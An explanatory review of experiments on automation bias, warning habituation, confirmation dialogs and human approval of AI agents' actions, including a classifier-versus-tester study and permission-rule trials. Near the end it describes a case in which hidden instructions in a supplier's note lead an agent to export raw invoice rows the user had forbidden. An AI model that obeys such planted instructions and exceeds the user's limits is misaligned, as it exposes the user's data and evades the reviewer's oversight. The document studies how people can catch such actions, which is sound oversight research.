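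Earlier research was more favourable to answering first. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors anchor on advice that comes first, and cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study with veterinary radiologists, as a precedent.

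### Labels that people only review

Developers often pay people to label text, then use the labels to train or test a model. A language model could instead draft the labels for people to review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme.

In the main experiment, workers chose from 20 labels for 200 excerpts about health and vaccination. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of labels from GPT-4, and some saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. Five workers labelled each excerpt.

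Workers applied GPT-4's labels much more often when they saw its suggestions. A majority of the five workers applied 40% of GPT-4's labels without the suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. All five agreed on only 8% of the labels when they worked unaided, but on 38% when the form highlighted them. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's list, which would lead a researcher reading the second set of results to think this motive was nearly five times as common.

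Workers took longer with suggestions, averaging 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with a list. Assisted workers were also asked to rate the suggestions, which may explain some of the extra time. But they reported more confidence in their answers.

GPT-4 also seemed to perform much better when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted workers' labels, although its labels were the same both times.

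Themes like these have no objectively right answer, so the higher score isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that the workers had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, shows people the model's labels only after they have made their own, so the model can't influence those first labels. The model's labels still included clues that people had overlooked, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

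When questions have correct answers, suggestions can cause mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw the AI's suggestions made more errors on the questions it got wrong than people who saw no suggestions. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. The reasoning may have made those answers more convincing without making them easier to check.

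*Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to review labels that an AI had supposedly added to tables of emissions data. They made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported, much like the taxpayers who had to unlock a field before changing it. People with less favourable attitudes towards AI were more accurate overall, even though they changed more labels that were already right. The accuracy of the labels on the first three screens didn't affect how people treated the next seven, which is some evidence against learned trust as the explanation, although three screens may have been too few to build trust.

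### Pre-written code reviews

A draft can also stop people from looking for things it leaves out. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in short programs and asked 29 software developers to review them. The developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated.

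| | No draft | ChatGPT's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | Median of 50% | Median of 50% | Usually all |
| Problems reported per review, including others | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's draft code reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, but developers who started from these drafts found no more of the planted problems than developers who had no draft. Those with a draft kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had identified and added few of the planted ones it had missed. Most of the extra problems in their reviews were minor. Their comments also covered fewer different lines of code, 371 compared with 484 for developers without a draft.

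The developers judged most of ChatGPT's comments valid, so keeping them wasn't necessarily a mistake. The problem was what the draft left out, which a correction rate can't measure because an omission has no wrong value to correct. Finnish taxpayers may have done something similar when they claimed fewer of the deductions missing from their pre-filled returns.

The drafts didn't save time, since the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. But the differences in time weren't statistically significant, and with only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after the developer has finished a manual one. They didn't test that order, which would take still more time.

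*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial of two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One presented an AI review upfront, and developers could consult the other when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the upfront review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### When the model is better than the person

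If the model is usually right and the person often isn't, asking the person to answer first may waste effort. In the meal experiment, the AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 42% for unaided people and about 57% for people who had its help. People would have done best by accepting every suggestion.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. An independent answer from a doctor would have taken time, and when it differed from the model's answer, the model's would usually have been the better one.

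But someone has to establish that the model is better, and notice if that stops being true. People who review its drafts are poor judges of this, because they tend to agree with it whether or not it is right. This can greatly distort a test. In Schroeder and colleagues' results, GPT-4's score rose by two-thirds without any change in its answers.

The same problem arises when a system refers its hardest questions to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used questions on which the AI had low confidence, since human help should be most valuable there. Participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. This reliance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

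Independent answers help catch errors only if they are reasonably accurate. In the meal experiment, unaided people were wrong on about 60% of the meals where the AI was right, so treating every disagreement as a warning would have produced mostly false alarms. Combining several people's answers would help, but only if they made mistakes on different ingredients and hadn't all seen the same suggestion.

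An organisation also doesn't need an independent answer to every question. Suppose experts answer 400 randomly chosen questions without seeing the model's answers, and another expert settles any disagreements. If they find the model was wrong on 20, its true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The organisation could then let people see the model's answers on most other questions and repeat the test whenever the model or the work changes.

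A random sample is much less useful against a rare but disastrous error, because the 400 questions may not include one. Asking the person to answer first can still be worthwhile for decisions where such an error is possible. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving cognitive forcing for the small share of decisions it is likely to improve substantially, partly because people may stop using a system that demands the extra effort every time.

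## Experiments on repeated warnings and confirmation dialogs

Most of the experiments so far asked each person a given question only once. Software often repeats the same question, and security researchers have long suspected that people stop reading a dialog they have dismissed many times. To test this, researchers show people the same dialog repeatedly, then change something important in it and count who notices. They need the change because a fast click may well be the right response to an unchanged dialog, as in the laptop experiment on interface habits.

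### Changing a dialog that people have stopped reading

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues gave 872 online workers five minutes to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and a status line counted the dialogs they had dismissed, so they had no reason to read it. After 22 copies or two and a half minutes, depending on the group, the "No" button started working and the status line changed to an instruction to press it to finish early. The researchers counted how many people pressed "No" the first time they could.

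Only 14% of people with a plain dialog did so. Some groups saw a dialog with an attractor, an interface element that draws attention to the important part of the dialog. The effective attractors also blocked the "Yes" button until the person had waited or done something.

| Attractor | What has to happen before "Yes" works | Pressed "No" the first time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | Nothing | 15% |
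| Moving highlight with a delay | The person waits about five seconds while a highlight travels to the status line | 59% |
| Moving highlight with a gradual reveal | The person waits while the text reappears letter by letter | 56% |
| Moving highlight with a swipe | The person waits for the highlight, then moves the mouse across the text | 43% |
| Swipe | The person moves the mouse across the text from left to right | 58% |
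| Type | The person retypes the text | 73% |

According to the paper's summary, the best attractors made people two to three times as likely to notice. This is cautious, since the figures in the table are three to five times the 14% for the plain dialog.

People with the plain dialog clicked through many more copies in the same time than people with attractors, which could have made the comparison unfair. But when the researchers stopped a separate plain-dialog group at 22 copies, about as many as people with attractors saw, only 13% noticed, so most of the drop in attention had apparently happened by then.

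Even in the typing group, about a quarter of people pressed "Yes" at that point, after copying out a sentence that told them to press "No". Some may have carried on deliberately, as one participant did because he or she was enjoying the task. The gains from attractors may also be slightly inflated, because people fed up with swiping or typing had more reason to try a new button.

### How much repetition it takes

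Everyone in the 2013 experiment saw many repeated dialogs, so it couldn't show how attentive people were at the start. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore varied how many dialogs people saw before the change. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change was about three times as high after the fewest dialogs as after the most.

In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the original software and 570 new participants. They also reprinted the earlier counts, which give the percentages below.

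| Dialogs before the change | Plain dialog, 2014 | Plain dialog, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The rest of the threefold fall in 2014 presumably came from a fourth group, which answered dialogs for two and a half minutes.

More than half of the people with a plain dialog missed the change even when they had seen only one earlier copy, which habituation can hardly explain. The instructions told people to answer as many dialogs as they could, and many evidently took this as permission not to read. The fall from 47% to 21% is therefore a better measure of the effect of repetition than the 21% alone.

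Swiping helped in both experiments, but the results differ on whether its benefit lasts. In 2014 the swipe and typing requirements remained effective however often people had used them, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues called them resilient to habituation. In 2019 the share who noticed with a swipe fell from 55% to 37%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance in groups of about 90. The lower figure was still more than twice the share with a plain dialog. Busse and colleagues didn't retest typing, so the evidence for its apparent resilience comes from the 2014 experiment.

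They suggest that the pool of online workers had changed over the years, perhaps because more of them were used to taking part in research. Whatever the reason, an absolute noticing rate from one of these experiments does not reliably predict the rate for another group of people, let alone for a real product.

### When a mistake costs money

Participants in these tests lost almost nothing by clicking the wrong button. In a further experiment with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues gave some of them a reason to care. Each dialog stood in front of an inspirational quotation and named who had signed it. People were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to 50 cents, and accepting a bad message wiped out the whole bonus. (Everyone could collect the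 full amount afterwards.)

People with a bonus at stake accepted bad messages less often than people without one, by 12 percentage points with the smaller payment and 14 with a payment four times as large. This gives some support to the idea that inattention can be a reasonable response to low stakes. But people with a bonus still made mistakes, and the larger payment helped little more than the smaller one.

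Without a swipe, people who saw 20 harmless dialogs first accepted bad messages 16 percentage points more often than people who saw only one. Requiring a swipe removed nearly all of that increase. It had no clear effect after only one or three harmless dialogs, so a designer who tested it only on new users might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

Habituation may not explain all of the 16-point difference. About half of the later messages were bad in the group that started with one harmless dialog, compared with about one in 20 in the group that started with 20 harmless dialogs. The second group had more practice at accepting, but it also saw bad messages less often, so part of the difference may be due to the low-prevalence effect.

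Busse and colleagues also found that people who lost a larger bonus at their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards. They took this as a sign that bad experiences sharpen attention. But careful people could equally have built up a larger bonus before their first mistake and then stayed careful.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Real warnings usually require more judgment than a line that says "press No". They contain a clue that the user has to interpret, and she may notice it and go ahead anyway. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in 2013 by paying people to review online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which said it needed Microsoft's Silverlight plugin and displayed an imitation Windows installation dialog. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In total, 2,277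 people saw the dialog, each of them once.

With a plain dialog, 61% of people installed the suspicious version and 63% the genuine one, so the misspelt name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the suspicious version and 60% the genuine one. The rate for the genuine version matters because a design could also reduce suspicious installations by irritating people so much that they gave up on everything.

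Of the 31 people who retyped the suspicious name and installed the program, 23 could later pick "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had seen the clue and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. Paying closer attention wouldn't have stopped them, because they were wrong about the risk.

The yellow-on-black text did surprisingly well here, with 39% installing the suspicious version and 65% the genuine one. In the repetition test, it was no better than a plain dialog. A highlight that is always there seems to work while it is new, which is also when companies tend to test their designs.

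### From minutes to weeks

Five minutes of rapid clicking is a poor imitation of months of computer use. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and their colleagues have studied habituation over longer periods, and have looked for it in the brain as well as in people's choices.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured responses to repeated warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second viewing of a warning and kept falling with further repetitions. The drop was much smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

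In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people over a working week using brain scans and eye tracking. According to an extract in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), people looked at repeated warnings less within each session, and their attention partly recovered by the next day if they saw no warnings in between. The recovery was too small to offset the decline over the week. Varying the warning's appearance kept attention significantly higher, and four versions were enough.

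Boing Boing's headline goes too far, because less activity in visual areas doesn't mean that people fail to perceive a warning. The brain may need less effort to recognise something it has seen before, and a glance could still be enough to reject a bad request. Brain scans can show that the response weakens quickly, but they can't show whether people make worse decisions.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings less and less over time. Among those whose warnings varied in appearance, adherence declined more slowly and was still high at the end.

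Three weeks is much longer than five minutes, but it is still too short to show whether variation keeps working for a year. People will eventually get used to all four versions of a warning. An earlier experiment by Kim and Wogalter, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite, gives some reason for doubt. People became more alert when a warning's design changed, but their habituated response returned when the old design came back. Variation also has a security drawback, because people who expect a genuine warning to look different each time may find it harder to recognise a fake.

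### Harmless notifications that wear out a warning in advance

People can ignore a warning they have never seen before if it resembles something they routinely dismiss. Psychologists call this generalisation, meaning that a response learned with one stimulus carries over to similar ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested it in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a small notification showing their score. Each person saw one imitation security warning, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, by which time they had dismissed 14 notifications.

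The closest match to the notification was a request for the user's location. About 25% of people allowed it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after the notifications. Approval of a similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose from 25% to about 39%, but this was significant only on a lenient statistical test. The researchers found no increase for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

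This result is consistent with generalisation, but the messages also differed in what they asked. Very few people agreed to save an unexpected program at either point, so they may have been reacting to the danger rather than to an unfamiliar box. An experimenter would have to present the same request in both styles to isolate the effect of appearance.

Vance and colleagues also tried to rule out tiredness by showing some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These people took about as long to dismiss the duck after 14 notifications as at the start, which is decent evidence that they weren't tired. But the whole task lasted about five minutes, and an engineer who has been approving requests for hours may well be both tired and habituated.

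A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which a different appearance or a different way of responding reduced the carry-over. This is hard to apply because software companies try to make all their dialogs look alike. That consistency makes a program easier to learn, but it also means that clicking "OK" on trivial dialogs trains users to click it when a dialog asks about deleting files.

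### What browser records show

The artificial setting of laboratory studies partly explains why they once encouraged the belief that users always click yes to warnings. In an experiment by Stuart Schechter and colleagues (2007), which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe, people did online banking while the signs of danger became more and more alarming. Two-thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with only one-third of those using their own passwords.

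In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published records of more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown people in everyday use. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings that a website's security certificate was faulty, and 70.2% of Chrome's. Only the last figure comes close to clicking through every time, although these users had been seeing browser warnings for years.

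These rates vary so much partly because some warnings are right more often than others. A malware warning usually means that the site is on a list of known dangerous pages, but certificate warnings are often false alarms. For a 2017 paper, Mustafa Acer, Emily Stark and colleagues at Google examined more than 300 million certificate errors and found that more than half came from problems such as a wrong clock on the user's computer or a fault in the local network. Someone who clicks through one of those warnings usually reaches the site they wanted and comes to no harm. A click-through rate therefore doesn't measure how often users make mistakes, and neither does the rate at which people approve an AI agent's actions.

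How browsers handle exceptions also affects the number of click-throughs counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again. Someone who visits her company's badly configured website every day for a month might add one click-through to the total with Firefox and 30 with Chrome, although she made only one real decision. Firefox also required more clicks to get past the warning, and people avoid extra clicks on consent banners and tax forms too.

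In 2015 Felt and colleagues reported on a redesign of Chrome's certificate warning that made the button for returning to safety prominent and put the option to continue behind a less conspicuous link. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but the team failed in its other aim of making people understand the warning. Many of those who turned back were therefore probably taking the easiest step, as others had done when the easiest step was to continue. This is a good result when turning back does little harm, but it's less helpful for a prompt where refusing also does damage, such as one that holds up an urgent payment.

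### A wallet that asks before every move

The studies described so far concern warnings about somebody else's software or website, but a confirmation can also ask people to reconsider their own choice. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with cryptocurrency wallets, which sign transactions on a user's behalf. Many wallets now let people approve a whole session in advance, a kind of standing rule, instead of confirming each transaction.

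Participants played Connect Four against a computer, and each move was a transaction they couldn't take back. In one mode they had to confirm every move in a wallet window, and in the other the wallet signed moves automatically. A search program rated each move from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the other legal moves.

| | With confirmation | Without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel like I have a better performance" (out of 7) | 3.61 | 5.48 |
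| "I felt frustrated or annoyed" (out of 7) | 4.54 | 2.57 |
| Games won | 21.2% | 9.5% |
| Average move quality | 0.698 | 0.647 |

People thought they played better without the confirmations, but they played worse. If this holds more widely, a company that relies on user satisfaction to decide whether to remove a prompt will make the wrong decision.

The evidence for worse play is fairly weak. The ratings come from 109 people, but the other two rows come from the 39 whose first four games the researchers had balanced between the modes. With about two games per person in each mode, the gap in wins is only about nine games and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The result for move quality was somewhat stronger (p = 0.022). The differences were in the same direction among 45 people from an earlier round who had tried both modes.

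Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by examining 66 moves that people cancelled at the confirmation window and replaced. The replacements scored 0.737 on average, compared with 0.616 for the cancelled moves. Thirty were better, 21 were equally good and 15 were worse, so people did catch some of their own mistakes.

But cancelled moves can't account for most of the difference between the modes. The 66 cancelled moves are the total for all 109 people, who each played roughly two games with confirmation. Even at only four moves per game, they would have made more than 800 moves. Improving 66 of those by 0.121 would raise the average by less than 0.01, and the gap in move quality was 0.051. If the gap is real, most of it must come from better first choices, perhaps because people thought harder when they knew they would have to sign, or because the interruption slowed them down.

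The Connect Four players also judged moves they had chosen themselves, so they knew what they were trying to do, and a second look could reveal a trap they had missed. Someone who approves an AI agent's command usually has no reasoning of her own to revisit.

### Was it the confirmation or the delay?

Chen and colleagues didn't record how long people thought about each move, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the confirmation from the effect of the extra time. Adding two groups to the experiment could separate them. One group would wait for as long as a confirmation normally takes, without seeing a window, and the other would see a window they could dismiss instantly with a key.

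Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several kinds of interruption with the fake Silverlight installer. One was little more than an extra confirmation, a small pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and click OK. With the pop-up, 55% of people still installed the suspicious program, so the researchers dropped it from their later experiments.

Waiting had a larger effect, at least when something on the screen directed people's attention. When a moving highlight led to the publisher's name without delaying people, 34% of those shown the suspicious name installed the program and couldn't identify the publisher afterwards. The figure was 15% when the same highlight came with a five-second delay, and 8% with retyping.

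A longer wait didn't help further. In another experiment, people decided whether to grant an online game either a harmless permission or access to all their files. With a five-second delay, 36% granted the harmless permission and 27% the dangerous one. With a ten-second delay, the figures were 24% and 19%. The extra time made people less likely to grant either permission but no better at telling the two apart, although each group had fewer than 40 people. Enforced waiting also failed in the visual-search experiments.

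Delays also seem to lose their effect sooner than interaction does. In the 2014 experiment, the two designs that stayed effective both made people do something with the changed text, so the designs that weakened must have been the static highlight, the moving highlight with a delay, or both. People can ignore a warning during a delay, but to swipe across a line of text they at least have to find it.

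Retyping still differs from answering a fresh question. If the dog owner has to copy out "12 Mill Lane" before her order goes through, she will almost certainly read it and may remember that she has moved. But her copy will match the assistant's version, so the program can't catch the error by comparing the two.

Forced interaction also takes time on every harmless prompt. Typing stayed slow however often people did it. The typical swipe took more than 30 seconds the first time but under five by the twentieth. By then it took about 2.7 seconds longer than a plain click in both the 2014 experiment and the replication. At £12 an hour, 2.7 seconds costs 0.9 pence. In the replication, swiping raised the share of people who noticed a change after 20 dialogs by 22 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and everyone who notices refuses it, the swipe is worth its cost only if a harmful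 approval does more than about £41 of damage. If designers use it only for a class of prompts in which one in 50 is harmful, the threshold falls to about £2.

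## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

A software dialog usually looks the same each time it appears, but an AI agent's approval prompts keep changing. One may be for running a test and the next for deleting a folder, so the reviewer has to judge a new action each time. Researchers can measure how well people do this by planting requests that reviewers should refuse. In three experiments from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of the planted requests. No single one of these rates is a good guide to how well people supervise agents.

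### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of the experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

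The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a program that reviews each action in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to Anthropic, testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

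| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If people had reviewed everything the classifier let through and caught the same 5% of its misses, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer adds little when the first misses the cases that are hardest to spot.

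There are several reasons to treat this result with caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default on most plans. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. Without those refusal numbers, the catch rates are hard to judge, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The post also calls the participants "professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who tests apps for a living may not know what a shell command does. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

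The testers also had no project of their own to protect. People in the online banking experiment took more care with their own passwords, so developers might catch more in their own code. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

A survey gives some evidence that the inattention isn't confined to hired testers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they check the work of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These answers don't show how often developers catch bad actions, since they may skim only the types of action they consider safe. But they suggest that a developer can review code carefully and still approve the commands that produce it with little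 scrutiny.

### How much difference fatigue makes

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the dialog experiments, where people also noticed less after more repetition.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one. If the timing wasn't random, the group that saw the swap late may have contained more of these fast clickers, who would have done badly at the fifth prompt too. The post also gives no group sizes, so we can't tell how precise the 5% is. A better test would choose the position of the swap at random in advance and make sure every tester reached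 it.

Suppose the decline is real and an agent proposes 1,000 commands, two of them dangerous. On average, 1.66 dangerous commands would get through at a 17% catch rate and 1.90 at a 5% catch rate. With no review, both would get through. With the classifier's 89% catch rate, the average would be 0.22.

Tired reviewers let through 0.24 more dangerous commands per thousand than fresh reviewers, who let through 1.66. Most of the risk in this example is therefore present before reviewers tire. If a better agent proposed only one dangerous command per thousand, even reviewers who caught just 5% of them would let through 0.95, far fewer than fresh reviewers did with the original agent. Reducing the number of dangerous proposals would therefore help more than giving reviewers a rest.

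If fatigue lowers the catch rate, each dangerous command caught costs more. At five seconds per prompt, reviewing 1,000 prompts takes 83 minutes. At a 17% catch rate, that is about four hours of reviewing for each dangerous command caught, or £49 at £12 an hour. At 5%, it is nearly 14 hours, or £167, though a tired reviewer would probably click faster, which would reduce the cost. The review might still be worth the expense if a dangerous command can wipe a production database.

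### Rules that people write in advance

People could avoid most of these prompts by setting a standing rule for a whole class of actions before they get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

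One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had screened the actions first. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excess actions. The third group of 35 set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

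The table gives the share of people who approved each excess action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Excess action | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
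| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who had written rules were the most likely to approve each excess action. They reported about as much sense of control as the other groups.

The screening model detected every excess action, whereas Anthropic's classifier missed some dangerous commands. But the screening model only referred the actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. A classifier that detects a bad action therefore offers much less protection if it asks the user than if it blocks the action. However, blocking causes problems when the classifier is wrong or the user would have wanted the action.

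#### Why most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 rule-writers made 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The screen for writing rules had nothing selected in advance, so the preference for "ask" wasn't a default effect.

A better explanation comes from participants' earlier judgments of two examples in each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, the person judged the two examples differently. For instance, she might let the assistant pay a small fee for something she had requested but not buy an optional extra. A single rule for spending money can't express both wishes. Of these 66 cases, 53 became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases, the person had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples, and 51 of those became "ask" rules. So people probably chose nearly half of the 114 "ask" rules because the categories were too broad, and nearly half because they wanted to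 decide each time.

Breadth can't be the whole explanation. Both actions involving private information were excess, as were both examples people had judged. A "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up that day, and keeping the decision open may have seemed cautious. Across all categories, "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions but also 11 that the user's tasks required, so people had some reason to avoid such rules.

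An "ask" rule leaves the user to judge an action later, when she may judge it differently. Rule-writers who had answered "never" to an example were later asked to approve a matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. Yan's data can't show whether they changed their minds once they saw the details or simply agreed to what was in front of them.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

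The 66.8% figure covers only the actions that people's own rules sent back to them, whereas everyone in the other two groups faced all seven excess actions. Rule-writers who felt strongly about privacy could choose "never" and would then see no prompts about private messages. Those who still saw these prompts were probably readier to approve. This would raise the approval rate even if writing rules had no effect on anyone's judgment.

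Counting every excess action removes this problem. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 excess actions. They approved 133 at a prompt, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 (60.4%) went ahead. Without rules, 40.3% went ahead. Counting only the prompts therefore exaggerates the gap, but it is still about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model-screened group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

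Recruitment is a more serious weakness. The study at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but it later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, to bring that group closer in size to the others. More than half of the rule-writers joined this way. Because they weren't assigned at random, they may have differed from the earlier volunteers.

Yan repeated the analysis without the late recruits and found an even larger gap of 25 points. That is reassuring, but only 16 rule-writers remained, compared with 34 people who judged every action and 44 in the screened group. If people were equally likely to be in any of the three groups, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. More people may have given up on the version with the extra step. If so, those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable or keen to finish.

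If the effect is real, fatigue doesn't explain it, because the rule-writers answered an average of 10.9 prompts while the first group answered 18. The low-prevalence effect doesn't explain it either, because about half of the rule-writers' prompts concerned excess actions, a larger share than for the people who judged everything. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already made the main safety decision, or perhaps a prompt seemed more legitimate because their own rule had triggered it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving some people a set of "ask" rules that someone else had written.

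The rules didn't clearly save time, either. Rule-writers took 128.8 seconds on average, including the time spent writing the rules, and the people who judged everything took 142.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, since people would only have to write the rules once.

### Showing reviewers what an action would do

Some requests look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the approval prompt shows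 that the user has forbidden this.

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media. Twenty reviewers used each display, and every reviewer judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The simplest display gave only a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

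The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the pending action. A sentence or two directly above the decision buttons described what the action would do, such as send the auditor an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows. The display highlighted the events behind this description so that the reviewer could check them, but it didn't indicate whether the action broke the user's instructions.

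| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement with linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half from the first display to the last, while the median time doubled. Reviewers became slightly less willing to approve safe requests too, but greater suspicion can't explain most of the improvement, because they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. In the signal detection terms used earlier, the distance between the two grew from about 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations.

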